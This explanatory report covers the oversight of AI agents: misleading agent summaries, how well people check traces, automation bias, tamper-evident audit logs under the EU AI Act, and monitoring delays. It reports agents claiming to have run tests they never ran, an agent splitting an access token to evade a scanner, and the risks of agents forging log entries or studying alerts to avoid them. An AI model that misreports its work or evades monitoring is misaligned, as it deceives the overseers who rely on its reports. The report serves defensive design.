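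A short summary does no harm if it describes the important steps correctly, but some of these summaries did not. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

The two researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. They sampled only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so this is not the error rate for summaries in general. Some of the 63 may also be true because of events outside the session. The language model that checked the same claims accepted 37 of those 63, so a deployer that wants a second model to check its agents' summaries should first test that model on claims that people have checked.

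Summaries that omit many actions are not much of a warning sign either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

The same study found that when an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the log. This would be a serious weakness, since departures from the plan are among the things an overseer most needs to know. However, part of the result is built into the measure, because only sessions with departures could show the effect. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the summary that matches the plan also matches the log.

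An interface can help readers find the original record by linking each claim to the step behind it. At the bank, "fetched the company's records" would link to the tool call that fetched them. "No sanctions match" is a claim about a result, so it needs a link to the search, showing the names searched and the matches returned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about a result that no logged step checked. The link should open the stored record, not another summary. Where possible, software should create the link from the tool call ID, because a model that makes a false claim can also link it to the wrong step.

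### How well people check traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza and believed a log entry that listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

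The second study tested three ways of condensing a trace. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These rates are only loosely comparable because each design was tested on different tasks. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart emphasizes the process but hides how well the agent carried out each step.

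For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace and compared it with the ordinary trace. Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea with a tool, also called HANSEL, that picks out the web pages the agent relied on, restores the filters and searches it used, highlights the relevant text and lets the user click around in the pages. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with ordinary source links, and could open the full trace in both cases. In both experiments, half the agent's answers were wrong.

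| | Zhang: source links | Zhang: HANSEL | Grunde-McLaughlin: ordinary trace | Grunde-McLaughlin: trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 168 s | 130 s | 271 s | 230 s |
| Correct on all answers | 75% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The times for HANSEL and its baseline cover every task that people got right, while the times for the checklist and the ordinary trace cover wrong answers that people caught. HANSEL's users also had to supply the right answer, while the checklist's users only had to recognise a wrong one. The counts of 13 out of 24 follow from the accuracy and confidence averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

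The new displays made people faster and more confident, but hardly better at catching the agent's mistakes. Across both experiments, people correctly handled 30 of 52 wrong answers with the old displays and 32 of 52 with the new ones. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

More worryingly, when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist (4.8 on average) than with the ordinary trace (3.6). The researchers had prepared the checklists by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had only claimed to meet it. HANSEL's weakness is that a user who looks only at the pages it selects will sometimes miss the one that matters, because it found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. Users finished half of their correct checks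 with HANSEL without leaving the tool, compared with 5% with source links.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias leads people to fail to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation without checking it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both kinds of mistake, with error rates of around 55% even when the information needed to catch the mistake was available.

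The bias also affects experienced people. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. The EDPS also cites police officers in Durham, England, who often followed a tool's ratings of how likely suspects were to reoffend. But as with approval prompts, frequent agreement alone does not show inattention. To tell careful agreement from automation bias, an organisation has to look at cases where it knows the output was wrong.

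Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events, tends to decline the longer someone watches, even when the system makes no recommendation. This decline often occurs together with over-reliance on recommendations, because a system that is nearly always right gives people reason to rely on it and few errors to keep them alert.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied both with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a fault that the automated checks caught in another, and had a silent fault that they missed in the third. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

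Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A green "checks passed" message probably makes this mistake more likely, because it is accurate about the checks but easy to misread as confirmation that the code is correct.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. Participants caught about 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round, although by the second round they had already seen a failure in the first. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate would probably have returned to about 39% instead of dropping to 9%. Anthropic's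 study of approval prompts, in which testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, gives better evidence of a decline.

An organisation might try to detect inattention by tracking what overseers do at their screens. Dissanayake and colleagues found little support for counting clicks or keystrokes. People who fixed a silent fault spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not fix it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not separate successes from failures, and eye movements did so only unreliably. Time was a better guide. People spent 10.8 minutes on faults they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself.

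Skill and feedback may help more than monitoring. The seven participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and the six who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent faults fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some or all of that rise, because every participant received the feedback.

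### When displays do help people catch errors

In two other experiments, displays improved accuracy as well as speed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the defendant. Reviewers checked whether each file met a list of legal requirements, such as proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time per requirement by over 25%.

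In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults in images with help from an AI system that was right only 70% of the time. They worked faster and more accurately when the system highlighted what it had found than when it gave only a verdict.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict with the trace experiments. A reviewer can read the cited passage and decide whether it proves the agreement, and an inspector can see whether the highlighted spot is a fault. When a web agent makes a mistake, it may have failed to look something up, such as a discount for local residents, and no highlight in the trace will show what it missed. The court study also compared people who had an AI assistant with people who had none, while the trace experiments compared two displays of the same agent's work. Some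 of the gain in the court study may therefore come from the assistant's answers and not from how it displayed them.

People may contribute most where they can judge a result directly. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. Of the agents' errors that anyone noticed, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26%, often by looking at charts and images of the results. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs. Based on these experiments, it may be better to have software compare records and people check whether the results make sense.

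Changing how people and agents share the work can also prevent errors that no display would help people catch. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising a web agent in a study with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but participants' success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Before the agent starts, an officer at the bank could decide which sanctions lists it must search, and the account system could refuse to open an account until the log contains a search of each one.

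## How audit logs are built and what they can prove

If a bank's account system waits for a log entry showing that an AI agent has run a sanctions search, the safeguard depends on the log being reliable. An agent that can add entries itself can satisfy the rule by logging a search it never ran. The log also has to serve as evidence for people who read it much later, such as a regulator who has never seen the agent at work and has no reason to trust the bank.

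### What an entry must contain

A stranger should be able to reconstruct an action from the log alone. The table shows an invented entry for one step by the onboarding agent.

| Field | Sample entry | What it tells a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48,213 | Whether the stored sequence has a gap |
| Actor | Onboarding agent 7, using its own credentials | Who or what acted |
| Authority | Case assigned by officer R. Lind; policy 12 allows searches and emails, but no account opening while a match is unresolved | Whether the agent was allowed to do this |
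| Model | Name requested; name and version returned; instructions, version 31 | Which system made the choice |
| Input | Reference to the stored application and case history | What the model had in front of it |
| Output | Request to search for "Anna Weber", born 1979 | What the model asked for |
| Tool call | `search_sanctions`, call c-3; EU and UN lists, edition of 5 October | What the application actually ran |
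| Result | One possible match: "Anna Veber", born 1979; no error | What came back |
| Time | Started 10:42:05.1; ended 10:42:05.9; reached the log 10:42:07.0 | When it happened, and when the log received it |
| Links | IDs of the trace, the enclosing span and the conversation; hash of entry 48,212 | What came before |

The standard trace fields described earlier include neither the authority nor the edition of the list, so the bank has to add both. Without the edition, nobody can tell a year later whether the agent overlooked a listed person or the EU added her the day after the check.

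For the head-CT software, the equivalent entry would hold the scan, the software version, the score, the threshold in force and the time the radiologist saw the flag. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, also recommends giving each training dataset and training run an identifier, so that an engineer can trace a bad output back to the data the model was trained on.

The log should also record what people do. If an officer dismisses the match with "Anna Veber", it should hold what the officer saw, the decision and the reason. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs, which cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors, are not enough to comply with EU law for high-risk work that people and AI share. It also argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out,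 and that a log of system events can look normal throughout. The legal claim is open to dispute, because the law sets out the log's purposes but mostly lets the provider decide which fields to include. The practical point is stronger, because an investigator who finds only "approved, 11:03" cannot tell whether the officer compared the dates of birth or approved without checking.

### What the AI Act requires

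Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to helping the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one group, remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not require input data that produced no match, so an investigator could use a log with only this minimum to study people the system wrongly matched, but not those it wrongly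 missed. A bank that copied this list for its sanctions searches would have the same gap, and a missed match is usually the more serious error for a bank.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

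When a model is hosted, the words "under their control" mean that each party keeps only its own part of the record. The bank has the application's log, while the model's provider may have the only copy of the reasoning. Neither article requires them to join the two. Article 12 also does not require a log in which outsiders could detect an alteration.

These duties, like the other high-risk rules, have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank claiming this exemption for an older agent would need a dated record of model versions, instructions and tools to show what had changed and when.

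### Standards still in draft

Two documents are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical content and the European standard connects it to the Act. If the Commission cites the European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

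Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier draft of the international standard, closed on 10 February 2026, and the text had since reached the final-draft stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first standard the Commission cited under the Act covers quality management. The Commission had not yet cited one for logging.

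The European draft may now move faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a draft that wins enough support at the comment stage skips the final vote. Comments are then held for the next edition. Providers would get a usable standard sooner, but known objections to it would remain unresolved.

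The German engineering association VDE summarises the international draft in its *EU AI Act* (2025). Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention all trigger logging. The logs mainly cover errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. They also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This list suits a crash, but it fits the bank's agent less well because a search for the wrong person finishes without an error. The draft also sets no fixed format, so two compliant logs may still be hard to combine.

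The European draft covers log protection only briefly. Its contents list puts the clauses on storage, retention, log protection and privacy on a single page, while remote biometric identification gets about three. The international text may supply some of the missing detail, since the European draft incorporates it into its requirements. For now, a provider that wants outsiders to be able to check its log has to turn to methods that computer scientists developed long before the Act.

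### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Gaube and colleagues' air traffic case calls for logs that nobody can alter. Some storage devices allow new entries but no changes to existing ones, although Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that their security depends on the device working correctly. A tamper-evident log may not prevent alterations, but it lets others detect them.

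The basic tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small edit gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

A toy hash chain is simple enough to check by hand. Each entry has a number whose first digit is the type of step and whose last digit is the count of results. To compute an entry's hash, we add its number to the previous hash, square the sum and keep the last four digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

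| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sanctions search, one match | 101 | 0000 | 101² = 10,201 | 0201 |
| 2. One email sent | 201 | 0201 | 402² = 161,604 | 1604 |
| 3. One account opened | 301 | 1604 | 1,905² = 3,629,025 | 9025 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the match and changes 101 to 100. The hash of entry 1 becomes 0000, because 100² = 10,000. Entry 2 still contains 0201, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

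A careful employee would also recompute the hashes of the later entries. Entry 2 now has 0000 as its previous hash, so its own hash becomes 0401, and entry 3's becomes 2804. The altered chain is then consistent throughout. The only remaining evidence of the change is the old final hash, 9025, which helps only if someone else has a copy that the employee can't alter.

Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values instead of the toy's 10,000. Nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. But a better function does not fix the weakness of the repaired chain, so the bank has to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, such as its auditor. If it does so every hour, an employee who gains control of the log at 10:50 can rewrite the entries since 10:00 unnoticed, but not earlier ones. The outside copy also reveals when entries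 have been removed from the end of the log. The chain alone does not, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3.

### A million entries and 20 hashes

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that the first of a million entries belongs to a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later hash. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the same check takes about 20 steps. With four entries it works like this:

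1. The log computes a hash for each entry: a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes them in pairs, so that ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results into a single root, H(ab, cd), and sends the root to the auditor.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the bank gives the auditor that entry along with d and ab. The auditor computes c from the entry, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd. If the result equals the root received earlier, the entry was in the log when the bank sent that root.

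A proof for a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty hashes are therefore enough for a million entries, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The auditor sees only the entry in question and no other client's data.

A growing log needs a further proof that today's version still contains yesterday's unchanged. Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a tree that provides both proofs, for cases where nobody trusts the organisation running the log. Auditors challenge the organisation to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. The size of each proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Their implementation handled more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits a second. If the bank processes 5,000 applications a day with 40 entries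 each, it needs to log about 2.3 events a second, so computing power is not a reason to omit these proofs.

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a 2013 internet standard (RFC 6962) (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). Web browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real site of a bank or a shop, and a company that issues a false certificate can help an attacker impersonate that site. Under the standard, public logs record certificates, sign the roots of their trees and provide both kinds of proof. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

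That system's strength comes partly from browsers and site owners, not just from the mathematics. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an issuer gains little by leaving one out of the log. The bank can do the same by having its account system require proof that the sanctions search is in the log. Site owners can also recognize certificates they didn't order. The bank has no easy equivalent to this check, because an applicant doesn't know which lists the agent should have searched.

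### What the hashes do not prove

The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes an open format for AI audit trails that combines hash chains, digital signatures, Merkle trees and copies of the tree roots held elsewhere. These techniques are sound, but they prove less than the organization suggests when it says in a press release that people affected by AI decisions need "mathematical proof" in place of logs they must trust.

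Audit logs do not prove that an entry was true when it was written. If a faulty connector returns "no match" without contacting the sanctions service, the log preserves that false result unchanged. Crosby and Wallach explicitly assume that the log is untrustworthy but that the programs sending events to it can be trusted. A digital signature on an entry shows which program sent it but doesn't show that the entry is correct.

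The hashes also don't prove that every event reached the log. A gap in the entry numbers reveals a deleted entry, but not an action that was never logged. Comparing the log with outside records can expose such omissions. If the sanctions service bills the bank for 5,000 searches in a day but the log shows 4,980, the log is missing 20.

If no outside party holds a copy of the root hash, the hashes cannot prove that a log is the original. An ordinary laptop can compute a million SHA-256 hashes in about a second, so anyone with full control of the log could rewrite it and compute a valid hash chain for the new version. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the regulator. Each log would pass every check on its own, and the auditor and regulator would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

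### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent can damage a log without malicious intent. A coding agent told to free up disk space might delete the largest files it finds, which often include logs. Agents can also evade oversight deliberately, as OpenAI found when one split an access token to get past a scanner.

Letting an AI agent write to its own audit log is at least as dangerous as letting it delete entries, because it could record a search it never ran. The code that runs the agent's tools should therefore write the entries, using credentials the agent cannot obtain, and send them to a separate system that only accepts new entries. The log can also include the agent's own statements, with a label such as "model output" so that readers don't mistake them for observed results.

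Separating an agent from the code that logs its actions fails if the agent can run programs with the same permissions as that code. The agent could then read the logging credentials or stop the logging service before acting. A coding agent therefore needs its own restricted environment, with the logging code outside it. The people who run the agent should also not be able to delete log entries, since an investigation may concern their decisions.

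Outsiders can sometimes write to a log indirectly. If the bank stores its log as plain lines of text, an applicant could put a line break in an email, followed by text that looks like an approval. The bank can prevent this by using software that stores the email in its own field and marks where the field ends. An instruction hidden in the email could still influence a language model that reads the log later, so a model that reviews logs should not be able to change them.

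Even read access to the logs may be risky, because an agent that can see which of its past actions raised alerts has the information it would need to avoid raising another.

### Clocks and the order of events

The order of two events can decide whether a bank broke its rules. Suppose the sanctions search finishes at 10:42:05 and the agent opens an account at 10:42:07. The search service's clock is three seconds fast, so it records the search at 10:42:08. If someone sorts the combined log by time, the agent appears to have opened the account before searching.

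Computers regularly correct their clocks against reference servers, which usually keeps the difference far below a second. But the correction can fail unnoticed, and even a small difference can matter when agents take several actions within a second. Logs should also use universal time (UTC), because local time repeats an hour when the clocks go back.

Dependencies between steps are better evidence of order than clock readings. The application can't receive a search result before the search has produced it, whatever the two clocks show. Engineers can make the log reflect this order by using counters, a method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1978. Each machine adds one to its counter at every event and sends the value with each message. The receiver sets its own counter to the larger of the two values, then adds one.

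Suppose the application sends the search request at 11, while the search service's counter stands at 4. The service logs the search as 12, and its reply brings the application to 13. The application then opens the account at 14, so the numbers correctly place the search first. The method cannot order events with no messages between them. For example, if two officers change a client's file on separate machines, the counters can't be used to determine who changed it first.

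A hash chain records the order in which entries reached the log, which can differ from the order of events because buffering can delay an entry. The sample entry therefore holds both the time of the event and the time of arrival. The outside copies of the hash also help establish when entries arrived. If the auditor received one hash at 10:00 and the next at 11:00, any entry between them in the chain reached the log within that hour, even if its timestamp is different, so the auditor could detect an entry backdated by a month.

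### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Investigators can try to reproduce a mistake by feeding the logged input back into the model. This often works with head-CT software if the vendor has kept the old version and the hospital has kept the original image, but it often fails with a language model.

Two runs of a language model on the same input can differ from the first word, most often because of a deliberate choice: models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Engineers can turn this off and always take the most probable token, but small differences remain, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 in that order gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

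Real machines keep more digits, but they may change the order of addition with the number of other users' requests they are processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one wins, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from that choice. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

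or 63% chance of containing at least one flip.

The agent's surroundings change too. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, the sanctions list has new names, and the agent's instructions may include the current date. The log can supply the old tool results and date, but not a withdrawn model.

A rerun that gives a different output is therefore not evidence that someone falsified the log. The log has to contain the output itself as well as the settings that produced it. Reruns are still useful for estimating how often a mistake happens. If the agent clears "Anna Weber" in 3 of 100 reruns on the logged input, the true rate is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. At that rate, the officer who handled the case was unlucky to encounter the mistake, but it will happen again at the bank unless the fault is fixed.

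### Full records and privacy

A log that allows all this contains passports, home addresses, dates of birth and the names of people whom a search wrongly matched with a criminal. It also records how quickly each officer works. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it, but investigators rarely know in advance what they will need.

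**Redaction** removes sensitive details before storage. This gives strong protection against theft because the bank never stores the details, but they are permanently lost. If the software blanks out names, an investigator can no longer tell whether the agent searched for the right person. A milder method replaces each name with a code computed with a secret key, so the investigator can still see whether the names in the application and the search were the same. However, "Weber" and "Veber" get completely different codes, so the investigator cannot see the near-match that the officer had to judge.

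**Access control** keeps the details but limits who can read them. Opening a client's documents might require a second person's approval, and the log should record who looked at what. These limits mainly slow down an internal investigator, but they can keep an outside one from seeing the evidence. Under the international draft, as VDE describes it, third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and later deletion. The organisation under investigation could therefore decide who may investigate it, so a contract should settle an auditor's access before anything goes wrong.

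**Retention limits** work well unless harm is discovered late. Suppose the bank deletes logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, and audits its sanctions decisions once a year. If cases arrive evenly, the logs for half of them are gone by the time of the audit. A company will have the same problem if it mechanically follows the draft standard's advice to keep long term only what law or regulation requires. EU anti-money-laundering law generally requires banks to keep records of customer checks for five years after the customer relationship ends. The agent's sanctions search surely belongs with those records, but it's less clear that its routine page loads do.

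Deleting an old entry would also break the hash chain that reveals tampering, so the usual solution is to put only a hash of the sensitive text in the chain and store the text elsewhere. The bank can then delete the text without breaking the chain. An investigator loses the contents but can still see that the entry existed, and if the applicant has kept a copy of the email, the investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. The program should add a long random value to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could hash every name in a customer list until one matched.

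Copies in backups are harder to find and delete. VeritasChain's format handles this with crypto-shredding. The bank encrypts each client's data with a separate key and destroys the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable at once. An employee could also destroy a key with a single command to hide a mistake. Destroying a key should therefore require two people and create its own log entry, and the bank needs a way to suspend all deletion for a case as soon as anyone suspects a problem.

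## Data latency: how delay builds up and what it costs

Data latency is the wait until data can be used. If each audit log entry takes ten minutes to arrive, an investigator who opens the log a month after an accident loses nothing, but the entry may arrive too late for an officer who wants to stop an agent. Data latency is also only part of the officer's delay, because someone still has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a command to the agent.

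The acceptable delay depends on how soon harm follows. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do. A ten-minute delay makes no difference to a monthly review of head-CT software, but it is too long for an insulin alarm if the patient's glucose will be dangerously low in eight minutes.

### A delay budget for a fast agent

Suppose the bank buys a smaller bank and has an agent update the new clients' records, one every two seconds. At some point the agent starts writing wrong addresses. The table gives invented times for each stage from the first bad change until the agent stops.

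| Stage | What happens | Time | Records changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission and export | The application records the step and sends the span | 5 s | 3 |
| Ingestion | The oversight platform receives, sorts and stores the span | 30 s | 15 |
| Waiting for the monitor | The monitor runs as a job every ten minutes | 300 s on average | 150 |
| Scoring | The monitor reads the session and scores it | 20 s | 10 |
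| Alert grouping | The system merges related alerts into one | 30 s | 15 |
| Response and decision | An officer sees the alert, opens the trace and decides | 900 s | 450 |
| Command | The stop command reaches the application and takes effect | 10 s | 5 |
| Total | | 1,295 s, or 21.6 minutes | About 650 |

The officer accounts for 69% of the total delay and the wait for the monitor for another 23%, so a faster scoring model or network would hardly reduce it.

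| Change | Average total | Records changed |
|---|---|---|
| Halve all five of the short stages | 20.8 min | 624 |
| Run the monitor every minute | 17.1 min | 513 |
| Get an officer's decision in 5 minutes | 11.6 min | 348 |
| Pause the agent automatically on a high score | 6.1 min | 183 |
| Pause automatically and score each span as it arrives | 1.1 min | 33 |

Shortening ingestion is worthwhile only after the last change, when it takes up nearly half of the remaining 65 seconds. Running the monitor more often adds little compute if each run reads only the new spans. If each run rereads the whole session, ten times as many runs can use nearly ten times as much compute. Most automatic pauses for rare problems will be unnecessary, because most alerts about those problems are false, and each pause stops the agent until an officer has looked at the alert.

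These averages hide the worst cases. A bad change may wait anywhere from no time to ten minutes for the next run of the monitor, and the officer's response can vary far more. Say nine alerts in ten get a decision in 5 minutes, while the tenth comes at night and takes 105. The average is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 105 = 15 minutes

although no alert takes 15 minutes. After the night-time alert, the agent runs for about 112 minutes and changes some 3,350 records. A bank should therefore set its limits by a high percentile, such as the delay that 99% of cases stay under. It should also measure that delay from end to end, because the averages of the stages add up to the average of the whole, but their percentiles do not.

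### What vendors document

The five seconds for export match the default maximum wait between batches in OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the code that records and sends spans. A batch goes out sooner if 512 spans have collected. However, the batch processor sends only finished spans, so a command that runs for 20 minutes doesn't reach the monitor until it ends, and the span that encloses a whole session arrives last. Developers can run their own code whenever a span starts, so they could send a short notice then.

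The processor's queue holds 2,048 spans by default and drops any that arrive when it is full. If a server runs 200 agents that each produce a span every two seconds, and one export hangs until its 30-second limit, the agents produce 3,000 spans during the delay, and those that don't fit in the queue are lost.

Cloud providers keep audit logs of the commands that their customers' software gives, such as deleting stored files. Amazon's log, CloudTrail, typically delivers entries within an average of about five minutes, but AWS doesn't guarantee this, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. If the customer has set up the destination wrongly, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver entries for 30 days, so an entry could arrive weeks late. Detecting unusual activity typically takes 30 minutes, and the first results can take up to 36 hours after a customer turns the feature on, according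 to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*.

*How fast is CloudTrail today* (Cox, 2023) measured a week of log deliveries to the accounts of Cox's own company, the security firm Tracebit. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of entries arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours, and Cox found nothing in the slow entries to explain the delay.

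Cox also compared a busy region of Amazon's cloud with a quiet one. The average delay in the busy region was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while nearly every entry in the quiet one took the full five minutes. He infers that the first event starts a five-minute timer and that later events join the same file, so they wait less. An intruder could therefore stay unseen for longer by choosing a region the customer rarely uses. The data come from one company, and other customers' delays may differ.

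AI providers' logs have delays of their own. Anthropic promises in its *Compliance API FAQ* that customers can query new events within a minute. OpenAI promises only "minutes-level latency" in a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The customer's tool then has to fetch the data. Elastic's connector for Anthropic's feed does so every five minutes by default, so the total delay can reach six minutes.

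Fetching by time window can also lose late events permanently. Suppose a tool requests everything since 10:00 at 10:05, and an event from 10:04:50 becomes available only at 10:05:20. The next query covers events from 10:05 onward, so it misses that event. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends overlapping consecutive windows by a few minutes and using event IDs to remove duplicates, or periodically querying older windows again.

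On GitLab's governance dashboard, the delay depends on the agent. Claude Code reports through hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session, but a background job sends Cursor and Codex sessions only every 30 minutes. That adds 15 minutes on average, enough time for the agent in the budget to take 450 actions.

A quoted delay also depends on when timing starts. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents got severe cases to reviewers within 30 minutes. If a company counts a 30-minute limit from the end of a session, a harmful action in the first minute of a four-hour session can take nearly four and a half hours to reach a reviewer. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 7,200 more actions before the session ended.

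### The queue for a reviewer

The 15 minutes for a person in the budget depend on how many other alerts are waiting. If one reviewer can finish μ alerts an hour and λ arrive, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, and that review times vary widely around their average. It gives these results for a reviewer who needs five minutes per alert and can therefore finish 12 an hour.

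| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Alerts take two hours on average when the reviewer is busy 96% of the time, though a manager might see that workload as an efficient use of staff. Filtering out 13% of the alerts, which reduces them from 11.5 to 10 an hour, cuts the average to 30 minutes. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue instead cuts it to about six and a half minutes. Even at 10 alerts an hour, one in 20 takes longer than 90 minutes with a single reviewer, so severe alerts should be reviewed first.

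The formula does not cover a surge. Suppose 30 alerts arrive in one hour instead of 10. The reviewer finishes 12 and has 18 left over. When arrivals return to 10 an hour, the backlog shrinks by two an hour and takes about nine hours to clear.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge in requests for human help on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog and added to congestion.

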